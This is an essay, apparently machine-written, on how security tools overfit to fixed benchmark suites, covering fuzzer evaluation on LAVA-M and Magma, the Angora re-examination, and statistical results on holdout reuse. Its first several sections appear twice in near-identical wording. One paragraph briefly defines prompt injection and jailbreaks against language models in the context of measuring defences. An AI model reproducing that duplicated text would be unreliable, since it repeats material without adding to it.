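# Overfitting to fixed benchmark suites in security evaluation

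## What a fixed test suite measures, and how tools come to fit it

Security researchers commonly judge a tool by running it on a benchmark suite, a collection of test cases with known correct answers. A suite is fixed when it is public and stays the same while people develop tools and score them against it. The suite is a sample, and a tool's score on it estimates how the tool would do on the much larger population of programs or attacks it will encounter in use. Developers can make this estimate unreliable by tuning the tool, which means changing it in response to its score. If the gain doesn't carry over to comparable cases outside the suite, the tool has overfitted. A score can also mislead without any tuning, if the suite's cases differ from real ones. The two problems look the same from outside but need different remedies.

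A fuzzer is a program that runs another program on many generated inputs to make it crash. Most fuzzers start from a few sample files, called seeds. The fuzzer picks one, alters some of its bytes, runs the program on the result, and keeps the altered file for further use if the run did something new, such as taking a branch that no earlier input had reached. Luck has a large effect on how many crashes a run finds. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) compared the popular fuzzer AFL with AFLFast, a modified version of it, on a program called nm. One AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found around 800, but the medians over 30 runs were 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast.

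A static analyser looks for vulnerabilities by examining code without running it. It might follow a value from a web form to a database query and raise a warning if nothing along the way checks the value. It can inspect code that no test input would reach, but it also raises false alarms about paths the program could never take. A fair score therefore has to count both the flaws it reports and its warnings about harmless code.

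Language-model defences are the newest of the three. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and models struggle to separate the two, as Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) note in *Chasing Shadows*. An attacker can therefore divert a model from its user's task by hiding instructions in a web page or an email that the model reads (prompt injection). A user can also write a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer has forbidden (a jailbreak). Defences include further training, filters on incoming data, and safety classifiers, which are separate models that label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. A lower rate is better, so a rate that is misleadingly low makes a defence look stronger than it is.

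In all three fields, ground truth (a reliable record of what there was to find) is scarce. When Klees and colleagues fuzzed cxxfilt, AFL counted 57,142 crashing inputs as distinct, but nine patches fixed them all. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) obtained trustworthy counts through the slow work of analysing old bug reports by hand and putting 118 organic bugs, mistakes that the programs' own developers had once made, back into seven open-source programs. Injected bugs, placed in a program on purpose, take much less work, and the LAVA-M suite holds 2,265 of them in four programs. Nobody has a full list of the flaws in a large codebase on which to grade a static analyser, or a list of next year's attacks on language models.

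Comparing tools also requires testing them on the same cases. Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found that most tested on a handful of hand-picked programs, with little overlap between papers, which made their results hard to compare. They called for an agreed benchmark. Fixed suites meet this need, and any harm they do has to be weighed against the difficulty of comparing results without them.

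### Four reasons for a flattering score

A tool can score better on the suite than elsewhere because its team built dozens of versions, scored them all, and published the winner, whose score reflects both merit and luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, under a policy that let some companies withhold scores they did not like. (The paper acknowledges that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.) Chatbot Arena constantly takes in new questions, so selection can inflate scores even when the test cases change.

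A tool's design can also exploit a quirk of the suite. Every bug in LAVA-M is triggered only if the input passes a comparison with a single "magic value", so a fuzzer built to get past such comparisons will do well on the suite regardless of how well it finds other bugs. This can happen unintentionally, since a model trained on labelled code will learn any incidental pattern that correlates with the label, such as a naming or formatting habit.

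Contamination is the presence of test cases in a model's training data. Evertz and colleagues measured its effect by deliberately adding test data to the fine-tuning data. With 20% of the test data leaked, the F1 score (a combined measure of how many flaws a detector finds and how many of its alarms are correct) rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the increase was almost linear in the amount leaked. Contamination is hard to prove outside such experiments because many developers do not disclose their training data. When a test set had been online before a model's training cutoff, Evertz and colleagues could mark leakage only as likely.

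The remaining explanation is that the suite is unrepresentative. Klees and colleagues found that AFLFast generally beat AFL on programs from binutils, a set of utilities for handling compiled code, but had no statistically significant advantage on image-processing programs. Testing only on binutils would therefore overstate AFLFast's performance as a general fuzzer, even if its developers had never looked at binutils while writing it.

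Selection, exploited quirks and contamination are all forms of overfitting, because in each the suite has influenced which tool people score. When a suite is unrepresentative, the fault is in the suite, and a tool's developers may have done nothing to cause it.

### The arithmetic of picking the best

Selection is the one explanation whose size simple statistics can predict. Take a tool that truly succeeds on a share p of all cases of some kind, and score it on n cases drawn at random. The score will scatter around p with a standard error of

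√(p(1 − p) / n).

If k variants all have the same true rate p and we keep the one that scores best, its score exceeds p on average by at most about √(2 ln k) standard errors. This bound grows very slowly with k, but it shrinks only as 1/√n.

If a team scores 100 variants of a tool on 100 cases, and every variant truly finds 50% of bugs, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The upper bound on the best variant's expected lead over 50% is √(2 ln 100) ≈ 3.03 standard errors, or about 15 points. The exact expectation is nearer 2.5 standard errors, so the best variant should score about 62%. This is consistent with each variant having roughly a 1% chance of scoring 62 or more, since about one in 100 should then do so. The team would report a 12-point gain over its starting version, all of it due to luck. With 10,000 cases, the standard error falls to half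 a point, and the best variant would score about 51.3%.

This calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent, which they seldom are. Versions of one tool share most of their code and miss many of the same cases, so their scores move together and the best stands out less. If the scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the expected excess halves, and the winner scores about 56%. Having many near-identical cases in a suite has the opposite effect, because 100 cases may then provide only as much information as 20, and scores vary more than the formula predicts.

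### What happens when developers reuse a test set

The formula also takes the variants as fixed before anyone sees a score. Real development goes in rounds: a team looks at the score, changes the tool, and scores it again. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and in principle it can do far more damage than picking a winner. (The word has another use in security, where an adaptive attack is one that an attacker revises in response to a particular defence.)

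Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a holdout set can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples meant only for checking. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by coin toss, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, took the 500 strongest, and combined them by vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, about 26 standard errors above its true accuracy and far more than anyone could get by choosing among ready-made classifiers. Each chosen attribute happened to agree with the holdout labels slightly more often than chance, and voting added up these small advantages.

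Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst submits a classifier. If its scores on the training and holdout sets are close, the algorithm returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and counts that answer against a limit. In the same experiment, the analyst using Thresholdout got a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

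In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler rule for competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so entrants learn nothing from small fluctuations. With k submissions scored on n cases, the Ladder's worst error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas a determined entrant can make an ordinary leaderboard's error grow in proportion to √(k/n). They tried the attack on an ordinary leaderboard with random guesses, keeping those that got more than half the labels right and combining them by majority vote. The result scored well above chance on the 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a vulnerability of the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the leaderboard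 uses few cases.

### Why ordinary machine learning overfits less than the theory allows

Those results describe what can happen, and when researchers went looking for it in practice they found surprisingly little. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images on which the field had competed for about a decade. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Then they split the change in a model's error rate L, from the old test set S to the new one S′, into three parts, where D and D′ are the populations from which the two sets came:

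L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracketed term is the adaptivity gap, which comes from tuning on the old test set. The second is the distribution gap, which comes from differences in the kind of image. The third is sampling error, which was too small to matter with 10,000 new ImageNet images.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet set. Each point gained on the old set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the models kept almost the same order. Heavy tuning should have produced the opposite pattern, with later models improving on the old set and stalling on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. They supported this with three new ImageNet sets drawn from one pool of candidate photographs.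 All the images were correctly labelled, and the sets differed only in how readily paid labellers had recognised the object, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points among them. They concede that tuning might have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which their method would not detect.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the distribution gap by using data from 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random, shows entrants their scores on the public part, and ranks them at the end on the private part. In competitions with up to 35,000 submissions, even the top submissions were typically less than 1 percentage point more accurate on the public part than on the private part. Most of the exceptions had non-random splits or very small test sets. One had a public set of 90 cases,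 and another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

I don't think this reassurance extends very far to security tools tested on suites with only hundreds of cases, such as Magma, which has 118 bugs.

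## What a fixed test suite measures, and how tools come to fit it

Security researchers commonly judge a tool by running it on a benchmark suite, a collection of test cases with known correct answers. A suite is fixed when it is public and stays the same while people develop tools and score them against it. The suite is a sample, and the score estimates how well the tool would do on the much larger population of programs or attacks it will meet in use. Developers can make this estimate unreliable by tuning the tool, which means changing it in response to its score. If the resulting gain doesn't carry over to comparable cases outside the suite, the tool has overfitted. Even without tuning, a score can mislead because the suite's cases differ from real ones. The two problems look the same from outside but need different remedies.

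A fuzzer is a program that runs another program on many generated inputs to try to make it crash. Most fuzzers start from a few sample files, called seeds. The fuzzer picks one, alters some of its bytes, and runs the target program on the result. It keeps the altered file to reuse if the run did something new, such as taking a branch no earlier input had reached. Chance strongly affects the results. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) compared the popular fuzzer AFL with AFLFast, a modified version, on a program called nm. One AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found around 800, yet the medians over 30 runs were 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast.

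A static analyser looks for vulnerabilities by examining code without running it. It might follow a value from a web form to a database query and raise a warning if nothing checks the value in between. It can inspect code that no test input would reach, but it also raises false alarms about paths the program could never take. A fair score therefore has to count both the flaws it reports and its warnings about harmless code.

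Language-model defences are newer. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) note in *Chasing Shadows* that models struggle to separate the two. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, to divert it from its user's task (prompt injection). A user can also write a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer has forbidden (a jailbreak). Defences include further training, filters on incoming data, and safety classifiers, which are separate models that label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. A lower rate indicates a stronger defence, so a test that overstates a defence's strength reports a rate that is too low.

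Ground truth, a reliable record of what there was to find, is scarce in all these fields. When Klees and colleagues fuzzed a program called cxxfilt, AFL counted 57,142 crashing inputs as distinct, but nine patches fixed them all. For *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) obtained trustworthy counts by analysing old bug reports by hand and putting 118 organic bugs, mistakes once made by the programs' own developers, back into seven open-source programs. This is slow, and it takes much less work to use injected bugs, which researchers place in a program on purpose. The LAVA-M suite holds 2,265 of them in four programs. Nobody has a full list of the flaws in a large codebase on which to grade a static analyser, or of future attacks on language models.

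Comparing tools also requires testing them on the same cases. Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found that most tested on a few hand-picked programs, with little overlap between papers, which made the results hard to compare. They called for an agreed benchmark. Fixed suites make such comparisons easier, and this benefit should be weighed against the harm they do.

### Four reasons for a flattering score

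A tool may do better on the suite than elsewhere because its developers selected it from many variants. A team builds dozens of versions, scores them all, and publishes the winner, whose score reflects both merit and luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4, under a policy that let some companies withhold unfavorable scores. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they acknowledge.) Chatbot Arena constantly receives new questions, so selection can inflate scores even when the test cases change.

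A tool's design can also exploit a quirk of the suite. Every bug in LAVA-M, for instance, is guarded by a comparison with a "magic value", so a fuzzer built to get past such comparisons will do well on LAVA-M however it performs on other bugs. This can happen without anyone intending it. A model trained on labelled code can learn any incidental feature that correlates with the label, such as a naming or formatting habit.

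Contamination is the presence of test cases in a model's training data. Evertz and colleagues measured its effect by deliberately including test data in fine-tuning. When they leaked 20% of the test data, the F1 score, which combines the share of flaws a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. The increase was almost proportional to the amount leaked. Contamination is hard to prove outside such an experiment because many developers do not disclose their training data. When a test set had been online before a model's training cutoff, Evertz and colleagues could only mark leakage as likely.

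The remaining explanation is that the suite is unrepresentative. Klees and colleagues found that AFLFast generally beat AFL on programs from binutils, a set of utilities for handling compiled code, but had no statistically significant advantage on image-processing programs. Testing only on binutils would overstate AFLFast's performance as a general fuzzer, even if its developers had never looked at binutils while writing it.

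Selection, exploited quirks and contamination are all forms of overfitting, because in each the suite has influenced the tool that people end up scoring. An unrepresentative suite is a fault of the suite, and the tool's developers may bear no responsibility for it.

### The arithmetic of picking the best

Simple statistics can predict how much selection adds. Take a tool that truly succeeds on a share p of all cases of some kind, and score it on n cases drawn at random. The score will scatter around p with a standard error of

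√(p(1 − p) / n).

If a developer scores k variants that all have the same true rate p and keeps the best, the winner's score exceeds p on average by at most about √(2 ln k) standard errors. This bound grows very slowly with k, but it shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases.

If 100 variants of a tool each have a true detection rate of 50% and are scored on 100 cases, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The upper bound on the best variant's expected lead is √(2 ln 100) ≈ 3.03 standard errors, or about 15 points. The expected lead itself is nearer 2.5 standard errors, so the best variant should score about 62%. As a check, each variant has roughly a 1% chance of scoring 62% or more, so about one of the 100 should do so. The team would report a 12-point gain that was due entirely to luck. On 10,000 cases, the standard error falls to half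 a point, and the best variant would score about 51.3%.

This calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent, but they seldom are. Versions of one tool share most of their code and miss many of the same cases, so their scores move together and the best stands out less. If the scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the expected excess halves, and the winner lands near 56%. Repetition within the suite has the opposite effect. Where many cases are near copies of each other, 100 of them may carry only as much information as 20, so scores vary more than the formula predicts.

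### What happens when developers reuse a test set

The formula also assumes that the variants are fixed before anyone sees a score. In real development, a team repeatedly looks at the score, changes the tool, and scores it again. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and in principle it can cause far more overfitting than choosing the best of a fixed set of variants.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much reusing a holdout set can inflate a score. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, the latter meant for checking. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, took the 500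 strongest, and let them vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, some 26 standard errors above its true accuracy and far more than anyone could get by choosing among ready-made classifiers. Each chosen attribute happened to agree with the holdout labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote added up these small accidental agreements.

Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns about the holdout set. When the analyst submits a classifier, the algorithm compares its scores on the training and holdout sets. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts from a budget. In the same experiment, the analyst using Thresholdout got a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

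Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so an entrant learns nothing from small fluctuations. With k submissions scored on n cases, the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas a determined entrant can make an ordinary leaderboard's error grow in proportion to √(k/n). They tried this attack by generating random guesses, keeping those that scored above 50%, and combining them by majority vote. The result scored well above chance on the 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a vulnerability of the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the leaderboard uses few cases.

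### Why ordinary machine learning overfits less than it could

When researchers went looking for this damage in practice, they found surprisingly little. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images on which the field had competed for almost a decade. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Then they split the change in a model's error rate L, from the old test set S to the new one S′, into three parts, where D and D′ are the populations from which the two sets came:

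L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, caused by tuning on the old test set. The second is the distribution gap, caused by a difference in the kind of image. The third is sampling error, which was too small to explain the results.

Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. But the models kept almost the same order, and each point gained on the old set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Heavy tuning should have made later models gain on the old set and stall on the new one. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. To support this, they drew three new ImageNet sets from one pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. The sets differed in how often paid labellers had picked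 each image as an example of its class, and average accuracy varied by 14 points among them. They concede that tuning might have caused a similar drop in every model, which their method would not detect.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) largely avoids the distribution gap by using data from 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random, shows entrants their scores on the public part, and ranks them at the end on the private part. Overfitting among the best submissions was typically less than 1 point of accuracy, in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. The exceptions mostly had non-random splits or very small test sets. One had a public set of 90 cases, and another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum.

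Blum and Hardt had already offered the explanation that a researcher who uses the test set only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods may produce such a narrow range of models that few of them fit the chance features of a test set.

Neither explanation carries over safely to security. A Kaggle entrant sees a score, whereas the author of a fuzzer or a static analyser can open a public suite, read a case that the tool missed, and write a rule for it, as narrow as they like. Security suites can also be small. Magma has 118 bugs, far fewer than 10,000 cases. These differences make overfitting more plausible for security tools than for image classifiers, but they do not show that it happens.

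### A test for overfitting

If a tool finds 90% of the bugs in a suite and 30% of those in real programs, the difference doesn't prove that its developers tuned it to the suite. The difference combines the adaptivity gap with the distribution gap, and the distribution gap could account for all of it. Either gap could also explain AFLFast's uneven record on binutils and image-processing programs.

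To show overfitting, an experimenter has to keep the kind of case constant. One way is to test the tool on a held-out set, whose cases come from the same source by the same procedure but have not been seen by the developers. Another is to rewrite the suite's cases to remove the feature the tool is suspected of relying on, while keeping the task the same, and see whether the score drops sharply. For contamination, the natural choice is a set of comparable cases written after the model's training data was complete.

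Both experiments need a control, since even the careful attempt to recreate ImageNet produced harder images. If a tool older than the suite loses as much on the fresh cases as the tool under suspicion, the fresh cases are probably just harder. The experiment that removes a feature also requires checking whether real cases have that feature. The more common magic values are in real programs, the less a fuzzer's dependence on them counts as overfitting.

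An attacker revises an adaptive attack in response to the defence being tested. Such attacks measure the defence's worst-case performance, whereas a fixed suite measures its average performance. They are therefore not equivalent to new cases of the kind in the suite, and a defence can fail against them even if its developers never tuned it to the older attacks.

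## LAVA-M: injected bugs and the fuzzers that solved them

Every bug in LAVA-M has the same kind of trigger, which several fuzzers can now satisfy almost immediately. Some researchers have studied one of these fuzzers component by component, and others have changed the trigger, to see which results still hold. This makes LAVA-M a useful first case for distinguishing the effects of tuning from those of a poorly chosen suite.

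In *LAVA*, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) built LAVA-M with a tool called LAVA, short for Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition. The tool can add a bug to a small program in about 15 seconds, whereas an earlier team spent about six months assembling fourteen well-documented old bugs.

### How LAVA adds a bug

LAVA runs the target program on an ordinary input file, labels every byte of the file, and follows the labels through the run. This technique, called taint analysis, lets it trace any value in memory back to the input bytes it came from. LAVA looks for values that are "dead", meaning that their input bytes have decided few or no branches, and "uncomplicated", meaning that they are computed from the input in few steps. Anyone who supplies the file can set these bytes freely without changing the path the program takes.

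LAVA then looks for a later point in the same run where the program passes an argument, such as a memory address, to a function. It inserts code that saves the chosen four-byte value, compares it with a constant at that later point, and adds it to the argument if the two match. The program then reads or writes outside the memory it should be using, and usually crashes. With any other value, it behaves as before. In one example, the file program, which identifies file types, crashes if the first four bytes of its input spell "lava".

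Finally, LAVA recompiles the program and runs it on the original input with those four bytes changed. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues checked 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs this way, and between 10% and 53% of them caused a real memory error. Every bug that passes comes with an input that triggers it.

LAVA-M consists of four small Unix utilities, each with many bugs injected at once. There are 44 in `base64`, which encodes and decodes data, 57 in `md5sum`, which computes checksums, 28 in `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, and 2,136 in `who`, which lists logged-in users. `who` contains 94% of the bugs. It reads a binary file with many unused fields, which gave LAVA a large supply of dead bytes. The total is also higher because two bugs triggered by the same input bytes count separately if the program picks up those bytes at different places.

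Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had tried other triggers in an earlier set of 69 bugs, each in its own copy of the program `file`. Some could be triggered by any value within a range. A fuzzer given five hours per bug found none of the bugs that required one exact value, but 79% of those that accepted about two million values. Bugs with the other triggers interfered with each other when they shared a program, so LAVA-M contains only the exact-value type. The team advised using a variety of triggers in any full-scale evaluation and hoped to release new bugs regularly.

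Other researchers adopted LAVA-M unchanged. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed a random sample of 150 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. LAVA-M was the most common benchmark, used in 26 papers (17%), while 91 papers used none.

### The cost of guessing four bytes

Four bytes can hold 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different values. A fuzzer that guesses at random needs that many tries on average to hit one particular value, which takes about 50 days at 1,000 runs a second. Getting three of the four bytes right doesn't help, because the program takes the same branch as if none were right, so the fuzzer discards the file.

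Now suppose that the program checks the four bytes one at a time, and moves to the next only when the last one was right. Each correct byte opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps the file and builds on it. A byte has 256 possible values, and the expected number of tries falls to

4 × 256 = 1,024,

or about one second of work.

Both figures apply only when the fuzzer is given the position of the four bytes it must change. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues gave their fuzzer a 768-byte seed file for the program `who`. If a fuzzer also has to pick the position at random in a file of that size, both times rise by a factor of about 768. Guessing the whole constant would then take more than a century, and guessing it byte by byte would take about 13 minutes.

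Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues noted that comparing the bytes one by one would let a fuzzer discover the trigger gradually, and LAVA-M compares all four at once. But a fuzzer can itself split the four-byte comparison into single-byte comparisons.

### Three shortcuts

One way, called comparison splitting, is to rewrite the program during compilation so that each long comparison becomes a chain of one-byte comparisons. *Steelix* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) achieved a similar effect by reporting each comparison's progress to the fuzzer, which can then locate the magic bytes and detect whether a change has brought them closer to a match.

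A dictionary, which is a list of byte strings that the fuzzer pastes into its inputs, avoids guessing altogether. People normally fill it with keywords from a file format, but for LAVA-M a simple script can collect the constants from the compiled program. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of a dictionary on newer programs, where most bugs had the same kind of trigger. In 24-hour runs, AFL found 15 of 861 bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one.

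On LAVA-M, the published tools other than Angora were no better than AFL with a dictionary, according to *Of Bugs and Baselines*, a blog post by LAVA co-author moyix (2018). He suspected that this reflected deficiencies in the dataset more than in the tools, and he did not think that over 2,000 bugs in the program `who` made a reasonable benchmark.

Redqueen, a fuzzer from 2019, records both sides of a comparison while the program runs, searches the input file for the value on one side, and replaces it with the value on the other, so it needs no prepared list. Its developers called this input-to-state correspondence. The technique works when input bytes reach the comparison unchanged or after a simple conversion, and LAVA selects for that property by looking for uncomplicated values. Because the bytes are also dead, overwriting them is unlikely to break anything else. Paaßen and Davi (2026),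 in *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks*, credit the technique with detecting all of the suite's injected bugs.

These shortcuts are also useful outside LAVA-M, because many real file formats begin with a fixed constant, and a fuzzer that can't produce it never gets past the first check. However, LAVA-M tests almost nothing besides the ability to match such constants.

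### The Angora case

The highest score in moyix's comparison belonged to Angora, which Chen and Chen (2018) introduced in *Angora*. They reported these results:

| Program | Listed bugs | AFL | Steelix | Angora |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| uniq | 28 | 9 | 7 | 29 |
| base64 | 44 | 0 | 43 | 48 |
| md5sum | 57 | 0 | 28 | 57 |
| who | 2,136 | 1 | 194 | 1,541 |

Angora found eight times as many bugs in the program `who` as Steelix, the next-best fuzzer. Some of Angora's totals exceed the number of listed bugs because it also triggered 103 bugs that LAVA's creators had injected but could not trigger.

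Chen and Chen attributed the performance to several techniques. Angora uses taint tracking to identify which input bytes affect a condition in the program, so it can change only those. It then applies gradient descent, a method common in machine learning. It treats the condition as a function of those bytes, changes each one slightly to measure the effect on the function's value, and adjusts the bytes in the direction that brings the condition closer to being satisfied. Earlier fuzzers had used taint tracking, so gradient descent was the main novelty.

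Kai Greshake studied Angora's code for his bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, aiming to improve on the fuzzer. *When Results Are All That Matters* (Zeller, Just and Greshake, 2019) reports his finding that replacing Angora's gradient descent with random search made no real difference on LAVA-M, because in almost every case the first input Angora tried already satisfied the condition. Angora had built that input by magic-byte extraction, which copies the constant from the comparison into the file. Random search did worse than gradient descent only when Angora started from a random input instead.

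Chen and Chen's own experiment seemed to show the value of gradient descent, but Zeller and colleagues found two faults in it. First, each method started from inputs that AFL had generated. AFL changes inputs at random, so it had probably already solved most of the conditions that suit a random search. Second, the experiment compared gradient descent with random search plus magic-byte extraction, but Angora's gradient descent also used magic-byte extraction, so gradient descent could hardly do worse than its closest competitor.

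When Zeller and colleagues wrote to Angora's developers, the developers agreed with the central point that a fuzzer which can copy the magic bytes to the right place will satisfy the condition immediately. They maintained that gradient descent had shown advantages on other kinds of condition, and Zeller and colleagues still considered it promising. The two groups disagreed about whether the published experiments supported it.

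The code also contained features that the paper had not described, including routines that insert fixed values known to cause numerical errors. Several settings had odd, unexplained values, such as a limit of 376 search steps per condition. Zeller and colleagues found that gradient descent solved a LAVA-M condition within 50 steps or not at all, so a lower limit should have improved the score. This suggests that the limit was not tuned to the benchmark. Angora's developers said the settings seemed to work well on most programs and that they had not searched for the best ones.

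The re-examination is also limited because it used the public version of Angora, whose recorded history did not go back to the time of the paper. Zeller and colleagues asked for the version behind the published results, but the Angora team did not provide it and replied that the current version performed similarly or better. The original code might have relied less on magic-byte extraction, but nobody outside the team could check.

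Chen and Chen also reported that Angora found 175 new bugs in five real programs, which is some evidence that it worked outside LAVA-M. A tool that was good only at LAVA-M would not have produced that result, though it doesn't establish that gradient descent found the bugs.

### Injected bugs beside organic ones

Three of LAVA's creators worked on the largest comparison of injected and organic bugs, in which Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on the four LAVA-M programs and 16 newer ones. Most runs lasted 24 hours and some lasted 28 days, for a total of 83.5 CPU-years.

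Three of the newer targets, built from the file utility, the SQLite database and the network tool tcpdump, also contained at least 50 publicly reported organic bugs. The fuzzers found hundreds of injected bugs but none of these organic ones.

The count of zero organic bugs found overstates the contrast, for reasons that Bundt and colleagues give. Most of the organic bugs corrupt memory without an immediate crash, so a fuzzer detects them only if the program includes an error detector called AddressSanitizer. The experimenters had left it out, but LAVA's bugs cause crashes without it. The 17 tcpdump bugs they examined need different command-line options from the ones in use, so no input file could have triggered them. In a later experiment, improved versions of two fuzzers occasionally found three of the four organic bugs in file.

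Bundt and colleagues also measured how far the bugs were from each program's main path, which they defined as the branches that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Of the 204 injected bugs in the three programs, 172 were at most one branch away. This is because LAVA can add bugs only along a path that some input has already taken. By contrast, triggering two of the organic bugs in `file` required a fuzzer to pass through at least two functions off the main path.

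When inputs trigger SQLite's known organic bugs, about a third of the code blocks they run are blocks that never ran in any fuzzing experiment. A bug's distance from covered code matters because the effort needed to reach new code grows roughly exponentially as a fuzzer moves away from what it has covered, whereas the effort needed to find a bug beside covered code grows only linearly.

The results for file complicate this explanation. The fuzzers reached all but 13 of the 1,831 blocks involved in its organic bugs and still found none of them, so the last few conditions must have been very hard to satisfy. Google's OSS-Fuzz had also been fuzzing file for years, so developers had presumably already fixed the bugs that fuzzers find easily. The comparison therefore shows that LAVA's bugs are easier to find than those remaining in well-tested software. They may be closer in difficulty to the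 bugs in a program that nobody has fuzzed.

### Rode0day and harder triggers

The 16 newer targets came from Rode0day, a recurring competition in which each round gave entrants new programs with freshly injected bugs. LAVA's creators had described plans for a similar service in *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016). It would supply fresh sets of unknown bugs on demand and grade the results automatically. By the time of Bundt's study, the Rode0day archive held 55 targets built from 12 programs.

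New targets serve as a held-out set and offer some of the protection against overfitting that Klees and colleagues had called for. They do not protect against a fuzzer that exploits a pattern common to every batch. If Rode0day had kept LAVA's original trigger, a dictionary would have worked as well in each new round as it had on LAVA-M.

Its organisers did vary the trigger. One newer version of LAVA passes the chosen bytes from function to function, as ordinary data would travel, where the original had stored them in one global array. Another makes the bug depend on three input values x, y and z, which must satisfy an equation such as

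xy − z = C,

where C is a constant. Copying C into the file is no longer enough, and Bundt and colleagues found that dictionaries became mostly ineffective.

But the equation is easy to solve. A fuzzer can set x and y to zero, which leaves a condition on z alone, the same single-constant problem as before. Several fuzzers did this to find a tcpdump bug that used such an equation. Angora typically found it in about 100 seconds, and QSYM, which solves a program's conditions as equations, took a little over two hours. AFL found it only in the week-long runs, after about three days, and probably because its dictionary happened to include C.

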